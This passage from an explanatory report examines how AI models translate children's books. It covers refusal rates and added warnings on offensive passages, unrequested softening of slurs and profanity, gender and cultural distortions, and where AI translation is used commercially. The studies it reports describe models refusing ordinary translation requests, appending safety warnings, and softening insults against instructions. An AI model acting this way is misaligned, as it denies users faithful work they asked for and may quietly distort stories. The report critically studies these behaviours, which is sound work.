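The court figures are a poor guide to how often models would have trouble translating a children's story, because the researchers chose the 100 most severe of 648 candidate passages. They caution against reading the results as failure rates for everyday work. In a related test on summaries of all 648, refusals and warnings became rare outside the 100 or so most severe. Most playground taunts are far milder than any of these passages, so the models tested would probably seldom refuse one.

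Folk tales with graphic violence are harder to judge. Gemini left a historical manuscript partly untranslated, which shows that old texts can cause far more trouble than ordinary sentences.

A warning that the AI adds to its translation is out of place in a bedtime story. A parent who reads the translation first can delete the warning, but software that turns the translation straight into an e-book might include it.

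As in the Slavic test, results varied with the target language. Llama 3.3 refused 1.9% of translations into German and 13.6% of those into French. Gemma 4 added warnings to 41% of translations into English and 20% to 23% of those into each other language. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute such differences to safety training that covers languages unevenly.

About 27% of the variation in whether a model refused or added a warning came from random differences between repeated runs of the same request. A family that gets a refusal may therefore get a translation by trying again.

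Another experiment with Llama 3.1 8B supports the view that training causes the refusals. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta had the model translate toxic text from 17 languages into English, then trained a copy further on translation examples. The extra training reduced the refusal rate in every language. In a sample checked by hand, the retrained model translated every text that the original had refused.

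None of these tests included the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Refusal rates among the five models in the court test ranged from 0% to 7%, so one company's model is a poor guide to another's.

### Softening that nobody asked for

Softened passages are harder to count because someone has to judge the strength of both versions. Ferrara and colleagues did this for English paraphrases. They collected 23,347 web sentences containing slurs, slang and other sensitive expressions, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one three times, with no instruction about tone.

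Ten native speakers with experience in linguistics then sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases into four classes, without knowing which were which: polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) and taboo (4). The researchers calculated the change in strength as follows:

**average shift = average of (class of the paraphrase − class of the original)**

The model softened offensive sentences far more often than it refused them. Derogatory sentences became 0.87 classes milder on average. About 59% became informal or polite, 38% stayed derogatory and 3% became taboo. Taboo sentences became 1.7 classes milder on average, and only 16% stayed taboo. The model directly refused 232 of its 70,041 requests, or 0.3%, though this rate covers all the sentences, including mild ones.

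These percentages probably overstate what would happen in translation. A paraphrase is supposed to use different words, so replacing an insult is partly what the user requested. The model should be less likely to do this when translating, because a translation is supposed to preserve the meaning. The sentences were also much cruder than anything in most children's books, and the version of GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024.

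Translation tests have also found softening, though without comparable rates. Nishimwe and colleagues report that Gemma 2 tended to use softer words for profanity unless instructed otherwise. In one post, a French speaker complains about a wake-up that was "casse couille", a vulgar expression for something annoying. The human translator wrote "a pain in the ass", and Gemma wrote "a rough awakening". The guidelines for all four collections in the study instructed human translators to keep open profanity in their translations, so the milder wording departed from the task for these posts.

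Softening also occurs when researchers are trying to prevent it. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (Ge, Chua and colleagues, 2025) covers online comments in Singlish, a colloquial language of Singapore that mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and other languages. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini sample translations that people had chosen for keeping the original tone. Its translations scored 4.09 out of 5 in Malay and 3.83 in Chinese, but only 2.49 in Tamil, where annotators found softened insults and polite substitutes.

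Safety training can't fully explain the Tamil result. The sample Tamil translations scored only 3.30, and many Singlish expressions have no direct Tamil equivalent. There were also only two Tamil annotators, who tended to give low scores. A children's story in standard English would avoid some of these difficulties, but playground slang is more like these comments than like a news report.

Translation can also change the strength of political words. *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) compared how three LLMs translated words such as "terrorist" and "militant" between Hebrew and English. ChatGPT-4 leaned left when translating into English and right when translating into Hebrew, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 stayed closer to the source. Few picture books contain such words, but in a war novel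 for older children, which one a character uses may matter to the story.

There is no good figure for how much newer models soften offensive passages. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to score how much the court translations sanitised the originals, but dropped the measure because the three LLMs they used as judges didn't score it consistently. A model that never refuses to translate might still soften many passages.

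### When the plot depends on the insult

In an invented novel, a boy calls a new girl, Amina, a racist name in the school corridor. Amina shoves him, and the teacher, who didn't hear the word, punishes only her. The rest of the book is about whether she will repeat the word to the teacher and whether anyone will believe her.

If the translation turns the slur into "silly", Amina becomes a girl who shoves people for teasing her. The teacher's punishment looks fair, and Amina's silence makes no sense. Even if every later sentence is translated accurately, a story about racism has become one about losing your temper. A child who has been called such a name would also no longer find that experience in the book.

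Dropping the slur does similar damage to replacing it with a plausible softer word, but the change is easier to notice because Amina reacts to something that isn't on the page. Making the slur harsher can also distort the story, for instance by turning an ignorant remark into a hateful one and making a later apology hard to believe.

It also matters who says the word. A story usually gives readers a reason to reject a slur used by a bully, but it presents a dated term as normal when the narrator or a sympathetic character like Pippi uses it in passing. Changing Pippi's term to "South Sea king" leaves her boast and the plot intact, though it conceals how a much-loved book once referred to Black people. An LLM that reacts mainly to the word itself may treat the two cases alike, even though softening the bully's slur does far more damage to the story.

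### Should a translator soften the passage?

Long before LLMs, scholars of children's literature debated whether translators should adapt books for their new readers. Van Coillie and McMartin trace the argument to the 1960s, when the British editor and translator Monica Burnes wrote that children's books must be "tailored to their new country". The scholar Reinbert Tabbert later objected that this leaves children little room to experience anything foreign.

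The Swedish scholar Göte Klingberg made the best-known case for fidelity. He argued that a translation should have the same "degree of adaptation" as its source, meaning that it should make the same allowances for young readers. He rejected modernising, abridging and "purification", the removal of things that adults find unsuitable. On this view, the translator should keep the taunt in the French school story as cruel as it is, because the author has already decided how much cruelty the readers can take.

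Klingberg's rule lets translators depart from the literal text, since he accepted that a book may need some changes to stay as accessible in a new culture as it was in the old one. If French children hear "gros tas" as fairly mild and a word-for-word English version would sound vicious, a gentler English word is the faithful translation. The rule is less helpful for Pippi's father, because it doesn't specify whether the translator should match the effect on children in 1945 or on children now.

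Riitta Oittinen, by contrast, regards adaptation as part of all translation. She believes translators should reach out to the children of their own culture. Her view supports softening a passage when, for example, a joking insult in the original would frighten a four-year-old who speaks the target language.

The Israeli scholar Zohar Shavit explains such changes by saying that adaptations often follow the ideology or stylistic norms of the target culture. Katharina Reiss, a German translation theorist, lists taboos among the reasons why translations for children depart from their sources. These explanations don't by themselves justify the changes. Adults can say they are acting for a child's good for many purposes, and in East Germany state censorship influenced which changes translators of English children's books made.

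Oittinen's defence fits human translators better than it fits an LLM told only to "translate this". She describes translation as a purposeful dialogue with the text, its author and its readers. That instruction gives the model no information about the child's age or the reason for reading the book. The norms behind a softened Tamil taunt may come from an American company's safety training and have little to do with what Tamil parents want. If a user supplies the missing information, softening becomes a person's choice.

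Disclosed revision is a compromise in which the publisher changes the passage, tells readers and ideally keeps the earlier text available. In 2023, it emerged that the British publisher Puffin had altered many descriptions in new editions of Roald Dahl's books. Augustus Gloop, for instance, became "enormous" instead of "fat". After strong criticism, Puffin announced that it would also publish the unrevised texts as a separate collection, so that families could choose.

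A note in the front of the book lets parents and teachers decide whether to discuss the missing word, though it does little for a child who never reads it. Critics of revision may still object that most children will get the softened version. For a narrator's dated term, these drawbacks seem acceptable in exchange for a book that children can still enjoy. A note would be a poor substitute for the slur in Amina's story, because the plot depends on the word.

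Disclosing changes is also harder with AI. Puffin's editors could list their changes because they had made them on purpose. When an LLM softens a passage, someone who reads both languages has to compare the translation with the original before anyone can list the changes.

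## Word choices that change how people and cultures are portrayed

Word choices in a translation can give a child a different idea of the characters, even without insults or wrong pronouns. A cheeky girl may become a naughty one, or a family celebrating a Muslim feast may seem to be celebrating Christmas. Such changes are harder to count than wrong pronouns or swear words because each choice can look defensible. Researchers have published only a few small studies of these changes in AI translations of children's texts.

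### Small changes to a portrayal

The sentences in this table are invented, but the source phrases are ordinary ones.

| What changes | Source text | Possible English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective for a girl or boy | German "das freche Mädchen" and "der freche Junge" (the same adjective for both) | "the naughty girl" and "the cheeky boy" |
| Disability | French "Léo se déplace en fauteuil roulant" (Léo gets around in a wheelchair) | "Léo is confined to a wheelchair" |
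| Ethnicity | Norwegian "en samisk jente" (a Sámi girl) | "a girl from Lapland" |
| Dialect | Neapolitan "Guagliò, viene ccà!" (Boy, come here!) | "Come here, young man" or "Oi, c'mere, boyo!" |
| Kinship and respect | Turkish "Ayşe abla" (older sister Ayşe), used for a neighbour | "Ayşe" or "my sister Ayşe" |
| Festival and custom | Turkish "Bayram sabahı dedemin elini öptüm" (on the morning of the feast I kissed my grandfather's hand) | "On Christmas morning I hugged my grandfather" |

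The German adjective "frech" covers everything from charming cheek to bad behaviour, so "naughty" and "cheeky" are both acceptable translations. It would be a problem if a model usually translated it as "cheeky" for boys and "naughty" for girls.

The wheelchair sentence has a different problem. "Confined to a wheelchair" presents Léo as stuck, when the French describes how he moves. A model may produce the phrase because it is a stock phrase in English.

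There is no good way to translate dialect. A grandmother from the back streets of Naples sounds like a schoolteacher in standard English. In an English dialect, she seems to come from somewhere in Britain or Ireland, and may sound comic when the author meant her to sound warm. An LLM will probably use standard English unless the user asks for something else, because most of its training text is standard. In *Human Translatorʼs Future in the Digital Age*, Muthu (2026) similarly found that ChatGPT used up-to-date English to translate paragraphs of a Romanian fairy tale full of archaic and regional forms.

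### What disappears on the way through English

Few texts exist in both Turkish and Hindi, so a translation system may translate Turkish into English and then the English into Hindi. Several early English translators of Hans Christian Andersen also worked through a middle language, using German versions instead of the Danish. Anything the middle language doesn't express is lost before the second translation.

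| Source text | English in the middle | Choice in the target text |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish "teyze" (mother's sister) | "aunt" | Hindi "mausi" (mother's sister) or "bua" (father's sister), among others |
| Czech "umyla jsem" (I washed, said by a female speaker) | "I washed" | Polish "umyłam" (female) or "umyłem" (male) |
| French "tu" (you, to a friend or a child) | "you" | German "du" (familiar) or "Sie" (formal) |

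In all three rows the target language has an exact match for the source word, and a direct translation could have used it.

*Gender Lost In Translation* (2023) compares English, German and Spanish as intermediate languages, where one system translates the source text into the intermediate language and a second translates it from there. Every source sentence made the person's gender clear. The researchers point out that when the intermediate language is English, the second system can only guess the gender, and a random guess is right half the time.

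A system with a masculine default is right half the time, the same as one that picks gender at random, but most of its mistakes are on female narrators. Suppose 200 Czech stories have 100 female and 100 male narrators, and the system makes 85% of each group male. It gets 85 male narrators and 15 female narrators right, half of the total. But it turns 85 girls and women into male narrators, and only 15 boys and men into female ones.

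Giving the model the original text alongside the intermediate translation avoids much of this. *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023) reports a trial in which GPT-3.5 translated passages from novels between pairs of languages such as Czech and Polish. The model first translated each passage into English, then used both the English and the original to produce the final translation. In a Czech passage whose verbs showed the speaker's gender, every Polish verb was correct. However, the English step did not clearly improve quality, so the researchers returned to direct translation.

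If the original text is unavailable, someone has to supply what the English leaves out. Korean verb endings show how respectfully a speaker is addressing someone, but the English "Come and eat" could be said to a grandmother or a child. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) describes an early remedy, in which a translation company's developers added a politeness marker to each English training sentence so that users could choose the level. In a small test, the Korean had the requested level 70% to 80% of the time. The user of a modern LLM can simply explain that a grandson is speaking to his grandmother.

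Some researchers see the loss as a matter of power as well as grammar. *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages* (2024), a chapter by native Bengali-speaking linguists, argues that machine translation flattens differences of gender and ethnicity, most often in languages whose speakers suffered colonial rule. The linguists draw partly on their own experience as regular users of these systems, so the chapter is more useful for explaining the harm than for measuring it.

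### What tests on children's texts found

The Saudi comic that Zemni and colleagues studied is about six animals who make coffee together. The researchers assessed the English translations using translation scholar Juliane House's assessment model, which separates overt errors, such as a wrong word, from covert ones, such as a tone that doesn't suit the genre. They counted 66 errors for ChatGPT and 7 for Claude. The paper's text gives 75 for DeepSeek, but the figures in its table add up to 77.

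Most of these errors have little to do with how anyone is portrayed. DeepSeek lost points for spelling the goat's name "Fayiz", and both DeepSeek and Claude for calling a basket "large" instead of "big". A few matter more:

- DeepSeek turned the falcon into an eagle. Falconry is an old tradition in the Gulf, so the bird is part of the setting.
- ChatGPT made the goat speak "gently" and gave the falcon "powerful wings", neither of which is in the Arabic.
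- The coffee is Khawlani, named after the place it comes from. ChatGPT used the name in the early extracts but left it out of four later ones.

The researchers' judgements are debatable. They say ChatGPT misrepresented a hot, dry desert by adding a "breeze", but deserts have wind. They criticise Claude for making the monkey the main actor in a scene of cooperation, although the Arabic sentence has the same structure. They also count it as an error that all three systems kept the Arabic word "dallah" for the coffee pot and explained it, because explanatory notes don't suit the style of a children's story. However, this was the only place where all three kept a Saudi object recognisably Saudi.

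They raise the question of bias only about the mare, which ChatGPT and DeepSeek called a "horse". They suggest that the book's author may have mixed male and female animals to show an inclusive Saudi society, and they worry about a machine automatically using the masculine. But "horse" is not masculine in English, and one animal is not enough to show that the models favor the masculine.

In September 2025 Muthu had ChatGPT translate three paragraphs of *Youth Without Old Age and Life Without Death*, a Romanian folk tale collected by Petre Ispirescu. The hero's horse is "năzdrăvan", which means mischievous in everyday Romanian but having magic powers in fairy tales. ChatGPT called the horse "quite a rascal", which turns a magical helper into a scamp. But this is a plain mistranslation and could happen to a word in any culture.

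Other changes in the same paragraphs all make the text less Romanian. The boyars, the old aristocracy of Wallachia and Moldavia, became "nobles". A "viteaz", a landholder with military duties to the ruler, became a "knight". The folk hero Făt-Frumos became "Handsome Prince". An English-speaking child would probably imagine a castle in France or England. Muthu accepts the prince as a sensible adaptation but rejects the knight, though both replace a Romanian figure with a Western European one. Three paragraphs are too few to tell whether ChatGPT does this regularly.

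Translation into Arabic seems to show the opposite pattern. *Machine vs. human translation of cultural dimensions in children’s literature* (Saleeb, 2025), a master's thesis at Misr International University in Egypt, compared ChatGPT with human translators on *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* and stories by Andersen. ChatGPT translated cultural references literally, with little adjustment. The human translators left some out, replaced others and made up for losses elsewhere. The article version, *Machine vs. Human Translation*, names the Andersen tales as *The Little Mermaid*, *The Nightingale* and *The Tinderbox*. It criticises ChatGPT for overlooking the values and sensitivities of young Arab readers, and recommends more specific prompts.

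Whether that is a fault depends on whose culture the translation should protect. A literal version keeps more of Andersen's Denmark and Rowling's Britain, and an adapted one is easier for a child in Cairo to accept. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT adapted less than the human translators did, but weaker evidence that it portrayed anyone unfairly.

In the dissertation *Children's Literature in Machine Translation*, Varla (2023) tested Google Translate, DeepL and ChatGPT on extracts from a Greek story by Eugene Trivizas about a witch who hates Christmas carols. Varla looked at invented words, wordplay, rhyme, repetition and animal sounds, then edited the translations to see how far they could be improved. Varla concludes that machine translation could be a valuable tool if people edit the output, but was assessing translation quality and did not set out to measure bias.

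Literal translation can remove cultural meaning as thoroughly as adaptation. *Literary machine translation* (Dam Jensen, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) tested Google Translate on 24 passages from a Danish novel for adults. In one, a couple buys "kajkager", cakes shaped like a frog and named after a puppet from a 1970s children's programme. Google Translate rendered the word as "kayak cakes" in English and "pasteles" (cakes) in Spanish. It translated most references literally in both languages, but more of the cultural meaning survived in English, which is closely related to Danish.

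LLMs also adapt some texts without being asked. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) found that models translating the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* clearly preferred domestication, which means fitting the text to the target culture, over keeping what is foreign. Models that reason before they answer domesticated more often. In Japanese, for example, some used a familiar idiom that kept the meaning but replaced the Chinese image. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Egyptian study, since the languages, models and texts all differ, but nobody can safely assume that an LLM will translate literally or that it will adapt.

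### A bad translation or a biased one?

A simple way to tell a bias from a one-off mistake is to translate matched sentences that differ only in the group they describe, and compare the results:

**difference = rate of the less flattering word for girls − rate for boys**

Counting errors can miss gender bias in word choice. Suppose two systems each translate the German word "frech" 100 times for girls and 100 times for boys. System A writes "naughty" for 30 girls and 30 boys, while System B writes it for 45 girls and 15 boys. Both use the word 60 times, so their error counts would be the same, but only B is biased, with a gap of 30 percentage points between girls and boys. No published study of AI-translated children's books appears to have compared adjectives for girls and boys this way.

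The largest attempt to detect cultural bias in LLM translations used a different method and other kinds of text. Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, built a framework called Translation Tangles and used it on open models from families such as Llama and Gemma. They measured quality in 24 translation directions but checked for bias only in translations into English. The check had several steps:

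1. A program compared each AI translation with a human one. It looked for words on its lists of bias-related terms that appeared in only one version, and for sensitive names or groups that appeared only in the AI translation.
2. It also calculated how similar the two versions were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. It flagged a translation only if step 1 had found something and the similarity was below 0.75.
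3. Another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the flagged translations.
4. Two people independently reviewed a sample of 1,439 translations, and a third settled disagreements.

The program produced 1,902 flags, of which 798 were for cultural bias and 744 for a category called sociocultural bias. Gemini agreed with 928 of them. The human reviewers agreed with far fewer:

| Translations in the sample | Checked by people | Biased, according to people |
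|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the program and by Gemini | 851 | 299 (35%) |
| Flagged by the program only | 294 | 14 (5%) |
| Flagged by neither | 294 | 0 |

The program was right about 313 of the 1,145 flagged translations in the sample, or 27%. The rate is probably lower for the full set, because the sample overrepresented flags on which Gemini agreed. If 35% of all 928 agreed flags and 5% of the other 974 are correct, the full set contains about 370 real cases, or roughly one flag in five.

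The high number of false alarms follows from the method. The program checks for translations that use different words from the human one and differ from it in meaning, and a poor translation does both. Suppose a human translator wrote "The family lit lamps for Diwali" and a weak model wrote "The family burned lights on the day." If "Diwali" is on the list, the missing word and the low similarity together produce a flag for cultural bias, although the model may simply have mistranslated the sentence.

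The program raised 220 flags on translations from Gujarati, 183 of them for cultural bias, and 46 on translations from German. The researchers conclude that models are more likely to repeat stereotypes when they translate from languages with fewer resources. They may be right, but models also translate these languages less well, and the program flags worse translations more often. The same problem arises with literature. On a standard measure of word overlap with human translations, the models averaged 12 for literary texts, 27 for medical ones and 40 for legal ones, so anyone checking fiction for bias would have many bad translations to sort through.

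The method is also likely to miss the changes in the first table. "The naughty girl climbed onto the roof" means nearly the same as "The cheeky girl climbed onto the roof", so the pair would probably score above 0.75 and not be flagged. The reviewers found no bias in the 294 unflagged translations, but the true rate could still be around 1% given the sample size. Sayeedi and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can miss subtle harm that depends on context.

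### What models write about girls, boys and distant countries

When a source word allows several translations, the stories that a model writes from scratch can hint at which one it might pick.

In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) collected 5,531 English bedtime stories written by GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. The requests had the form "I am a Persian father. Write a bedtime story for my daughter", with different parents, children, nationalities, ethnicities and religions. Two people listed the main character's traits in 1,000 stories, and GPT-4o listed them in the rest.

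Traits related to appearance were 55.26% more common in stories for girls than in stories for boys. The words most closely linked to girls included "hair", "gentle" and "loving", while those most closely linked to boys included "adventurous", "hero" and "brave".

Settings were at least as predictable. When the parent was Middle Eastern, 76% of the stories took place in a desert, while 74% of the stories with white parents had a magical setting. The words "carpet" and "ancient" were typical of the stories with Middle Eastern parents. A toxicity detector would not flag these patterns, and the stories had an average toxicity score of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

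These habits vary between languages. Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BIASEDTALES-ML*, generated 349,920 children's stories in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili. Native speakers prepared the requests, and the models wrote directly in each language, so the stories are not translations. The researchers compared stories for boys and girls with this score:

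**score = ln(share of a type of word in boys' stories ÷ share in girls' stories)**

If words about intelligence make up 12% of the descriptions in boys' stories and 6% in girls', the score is ln(2), or about 0.69. If the shares are reversed, the score is −0.69.

The two larger models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, used more words about warmth and relationships for girls in every language. For boys, Qwen favoured words about intelligence, especially in Arabic and Russian, while Llama favoured words about taking action, especially in Japanese and Spanish. A model that looks fairly balanced in English may therefore not be balanced in the language a family reads.

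The Swahili results need particular caution because only about half of the stories meant to be in Swahili passed an automatic language check. All three models were also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer much larger ones.

These studies can only suggest where to look for bias in translations, such as in ambiguous adjectives like "frech" and in vague settings. For example, a Moroccan author's "khla", an empty place outside town, could be translated into English as "wasteland", "countryside" or "desert", and a model that associates Arab children with deserts may favour "desert".

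### When adaptation becomes misrepresentation

Translators of children's books have always changed foods, names and customs, and many would say that critics of AI are complaining about ordinary practice. A six-year-old who is interrupted by three unknown words on a page may stop listening. If a Turkish boy eats a simit (a ring of bread with sesame seeds) on the way to school, translating it as "bagel" lets the story continue and harms nobody.

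Keeping the foreign word also has drawbacks. A dallah is an everyday pot to a Saudi child, but leaving the word in Arabic and explaining it in brackets can make the pot seem like a museum piece. A translation full of such words may make an ordinary family seem exotic. "Coffee pot" doesn't tell readers what kind of pot it is, but it preserves the feeling that these animals are at home.

To judge a word choice, it helps to ask what a child would believe about the characters after reading the translation, and whether the original supports that belief. The word's origin can't answer this. A child who reads "bagel" would believe that a boy ate bread on his way to school, which is nearly right, but a child who reads "On Christmas morning" would believe that a Muslim family is Christian. The translation of the invented Turkish sentence also dropped the kiss on the grandfather's hand, a gesture of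 respect that shows how this family treats its elders.

*BIASEDTALES-ML* and related work contain little about this distinction, but *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes it in its benchmark's scoring. It asks evaluators to judge, as a target-language reader would, whether a translation suits that reader's culture while keeping the core cultural elements. By that standard, translating "simit" as "bagel" could score well in a story about being late for school, but badly in one about a family that bakes simit for a living.

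Adapting only part of a story to another culture can be worse than adapting all of it or none of it. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) studies how Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro respond when a user asks them to adapt school maths problems to another country. Each model translated 60 problems into seven languages, and the researchers tracked 6,489 details to find out whether the changes reflected real knowledge of a culture or only replaced surface features. If a model changes Easter to Eid but keeps the eggs, as in the paper's title, it describes a celebration that neither culture has. In a picture book, the adapted text can also clash with the illustrations, for example when the text describes a Christmas morning and the drawing shows a mosque.

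Changing boyars to nobles in one story is a small loss, but the loss grows when similar changes are repeated across many books. If every Romanian, Turkish and Saudi book goes through the same model and comes out with knights, bagels and Christmas, a child who reads widely may conclude that people everywhere live much like the child's own family. Human translators would differ in what they replaced, but a popular model can make the same substitution in thousands of homes.

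## Which children are most exposed

A wrong pronoun or a lost Eid feast affects a child only if the translation reaches that child. A boy in London who reads British picture books may never come across one, while a girl whose storybooks all come out of a translation app may hear several in an evening. Four factors determine how exposed a child is:

1. How much of the child's reading is AI-translated.
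2. How often AI translation goes wrong in the child's language.
3. Whether someone who knows both languages checks the text first.
4. How readily the child can notice a change or question it.

The factors multiply. The table applies them to two imaginary children, with invented numbers.

| | Child A | Child B |
|---|---|---|
| Books read in a year | 100 | 20 |
| Share that is AI-translated | 5% | 50% |
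| Unwanted changes per translated book | 4 | 10 |
| Share of changes that the checker misses | 50% | 100% (no checker) |
| Share of the rest that the child doesn't notice | 90% | 95% |
| Changes the child takes in | 9 | 95 |

Child B reads a fifth as many books as Child A but takes in about ten times as many changes. Exposure is zero if any factor is zero, so a model that translates terribly into some language exposes no child until somebody uses it to translate a children's book into that language.

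The sum is crude because it gives calling a hedgehog "he" the same weight as using a racist slur. Nobody has real numbers for it in any language, though there is some evidence for the first two factors.

### Where AI already translates books

Most of the evidence comes from commercial services, and little of it concerns children. The best-documented service is Kindle Translate, which Amazon offers to self-publishing e-book authors. It translates between English and Spanish, German, French, Italian or Portuguese. Amazon (2025) reports, in an announcement last updated in June 2026, that thousands of authors have used the service and that customers have read millions of translated pages.

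Most picture books don't qualify for Kindle Translate. Amazon's *Kindle Translate Eligibility and Troubleshooting* requires that an e-book's text rearrange itself to fit the screen, but picture books need a fixed layout, according to Vappingo's *Formatting Children's Books for KDP*, a software vendor's guide for authors. Amazon also excludes public-domain books such as the Grimms' tales, although an author's own retelling is eligible. Chapter books and novels for older children can qualify, but Amazon's figures don't show how many have.

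The books that do get in are checked mostly automatically. Amazon's *Kindle Translate Quality* lists mistranslations, added or missing content and "gender consistency in character references" among the things checked. A consistency check should catch a fox who changes from "he" to "she" halfway through the story, but it would probably miss a fox who is "he" on every page when the author never specified a sex.

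Authors can preview a translation, but those who need the service probably can't read the language it translates into. Amazon's *Getting Started with Kindle Translate* also describes a setting that translates and publishes a book automatically whenever Amazon adds a language. Amazon says customers give the translations more than four stars on average, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because few of them will have compared the text with the original.

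GlobeScribe, a British company, charges $100 to translate a novel into one of five languages and had done several hundred translations by October 2025 (Publishers Weekly, 2025). MultiLingual's *GlobeScribe AI Translation Service for Fiction Sparks Debate Among Translators* describes the company's main market as crime, thrillers and romance. Leanpub openly sells GPT-4 translations that may reach a paying reader before anyone fluent in the language has read them. A self-published children's author would have access to the same price and speed, though none of this is evidence about children's books.

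The Indian company Ailaysa is more relevant to children who speak smaller languages. Its languages include Tamil, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. It has processed over 200 books and uses human editors before and after the AI. Co-founder Senthil Nathan told Publishers Weekly that even 99% accuracy would leave 900 wrong words in a 300-page book. At that rate, a 500-word picture book would have five wrong words.

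Established publishers are more discreet. GlobeScribe's co-founder Fred Freeman says the five largest English-language publishers are running trials without publicizing them. According to Publishers Weekly, HarperCollins France has confirmed that it is testing AI-assisted translation for Harlequin, its romance line. In a 2026 survey of 1,785 translators by the European Council of Literary Translators' Associations, about a third had been offered post-editing work, which means correcting a machine's translation, and most of those declined. Facchini (2026), in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*, reports these results alongside a smaller Czech survey of people in publishing, who used AI more for related tasks, such as research and promotional copy, than for editing itself. The figures cover literary translators and publishing staff in general, so those for children's books could differ.

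The editor-in-chief of the Estonian publisher Tänapäev said in September 2026 that AI had entered both translation and illustration. The children's book examples in Daily Baltic's *AI is making inroads into book translation and illustration* (2026) concern only pictures. They still matter for translation, because an AI tool illustrating a text with a mistaken "he" might draw a father bear where the original had a mother.

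### Open libraries, story times and homes

StoryWeaver, the free online library that supplied *The Tree Rhyme*, has children's books in about 350 languages, 225 of them Indigenous. An editorial team works with freelance translators, and users anywhere can translate stories too, according to *The StoryWeaver Origin Story*, an article from the Indigenous rights organisation Cultural Survival. The site offers translators its own tools, including phrase dictionaries for a few Indigenous languages.

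There is little sign that AI translates these books. In an account written during the pandemic, Pratham Books, the Indian non-profit that runs StoryWeaver, mentioned only "exploring the possibilities of AI". Microsoft lists a news article about an AI translation tool. The article features Sanjib Chaudhary, a Kochila Tharu speaker who discovered StoryWeaver while looking for books to read to a seven-year-old daughter. This link between the library and AI translation isn't evidence that AI translated any particular storybook.

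AI translations could easily get into such a library, though. The stories have open licences, so a volunteer may legally paste one into ChatGPT and upload the translation. By Pratham Books' count, each original leads to 12 further versions, and a translator who starts from a faulty version will copy its faults. Readers can flag an inappropriate story on the site, but a correction there won't change the copies teachers have already printed for class.

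The clearest account of a machine helping to translate for real children is ALSC Blog's *Translating Books and Songs for Bilingual Family Story Time* (2026), by Maria Leon-Roman, a children's librarian in Seattle. Leon-Roman runs a story time in English and Spanish and found few Spanish titles on its themes. Leon-Roman translates books by hand, puts the text through Google Translate to catch grammatical errors, then prints it and tapes it into the book. Because a person translates and the machine checks, the children are much less exposed than they would be if the machine translated and a person checked. The grammar check could still introduce a masculine ending, but Leon-Roman grew up speaking and reading Spanish and would have a good chance of spotting it.

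Private use at home is probably the largest gap in the evidence. A parent with a phone can photograph a page and read out a translation within seconds, and no survey appears to have counted how many parents do this.

### How much worse translation gets in smaller languages

The most useful evidence on the second factor is a set of human ratings in *Omnilingual MT*, the Meta study whose toxicity figures appeared earlier. Alastruey and colleagues had three people score each translated sentence from 1 to 5, mainly for how well it kept the meaning, and used the middle score. The test covered 57 translation directions and 80 languages. In each direction, it compared one of Meta's new systems with whichever rival open model had done best in automatic tests, such as Google's Gemma 3 27B.

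A "high-resource" language here has at least a million sentences paired with translations.

| Direction of translation | Directions tested | Meta's new system | Best open rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| High- to high-resource | 16 | 4.03 | 3.45 |
| High- to low-resource | 18 | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| Low- to high-resource | 15 | 3.26 | 2.69 |
| Low- to low-resource | 8 | 2.96 | 2.66 |

The second row matters most for children because it includes cases like a Spanish picture book translated into an Indigenous language of Mexico. The researchers call a score of 4 "really good" and treat an average of 2.5 as roughly the point where a system conveys the core meaning of most sentences. Meta's system scores above that point, and its rivals score far below it. When both languages were high-resource, the rivals scored 1.84 points higher than in this row, and Meta's system scored 1.04 points higher. Better training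 narrows the gap between large and small languages, but it remains wide.

Translating out of a small language works better than translating into it, because models can often understand a language that they can't write. The rival systems scored 2.69 when translating out of one. An English-speaking child reading a translated Wolof folk tale will therefore tend to get a more accurate book than a Wolof-speaking child reading a translated English one.

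Scores differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. For Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language, both systems got the lowest score on most sentences. Results for the smallest languages are worse than the table shows, because the researchers stopped rating some translation directions after more than 80% of the first batch got the lowest score.

The amount of training text can't be the whole explanation. The rival systems did better between two low-resource languages than from a high-resource language into a low-resource one, which suggests that the particular languages in each group also affected the averages. The test texts weren't children's books. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini weren't tested, so someone translating a story with one of them might get a better result.

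A low score also doesn't necessarily mean more bias. Yoruba and Igbo use one pronoun for "he" and "she", so an English story translated into either can't acquire a masculine pronoun, however poor the translation. Portuguese has plenty of training text, yet the masculine default was very strong in translations from Chinese into Portuguese. Children who read in a large European language are mainly exposed to fluent text that makes too many characters male. Those who read in a small language are mainly exposed to mistranslation and nonsense, and perhaps to insults that a low average toxicity rate across many languages would hide.

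Mediocre translations may do more damage than the worst ones. Any Tzotzil speaker would put aside a text that scored 1, but a text that scored 3 may read well enough for a busy teacher to print it with a wrong or insulting word still in it.

### Who can catch a mistake

An adult who knows only the language of the translation can skip an insult when reading aloud, but cannot tell that the Hungarian original didn't specify a hedgehog's sex or that a bully's slur has become "silly". Nearly everyone who reads translated books is in this position, so they miss changes that read smoothly.

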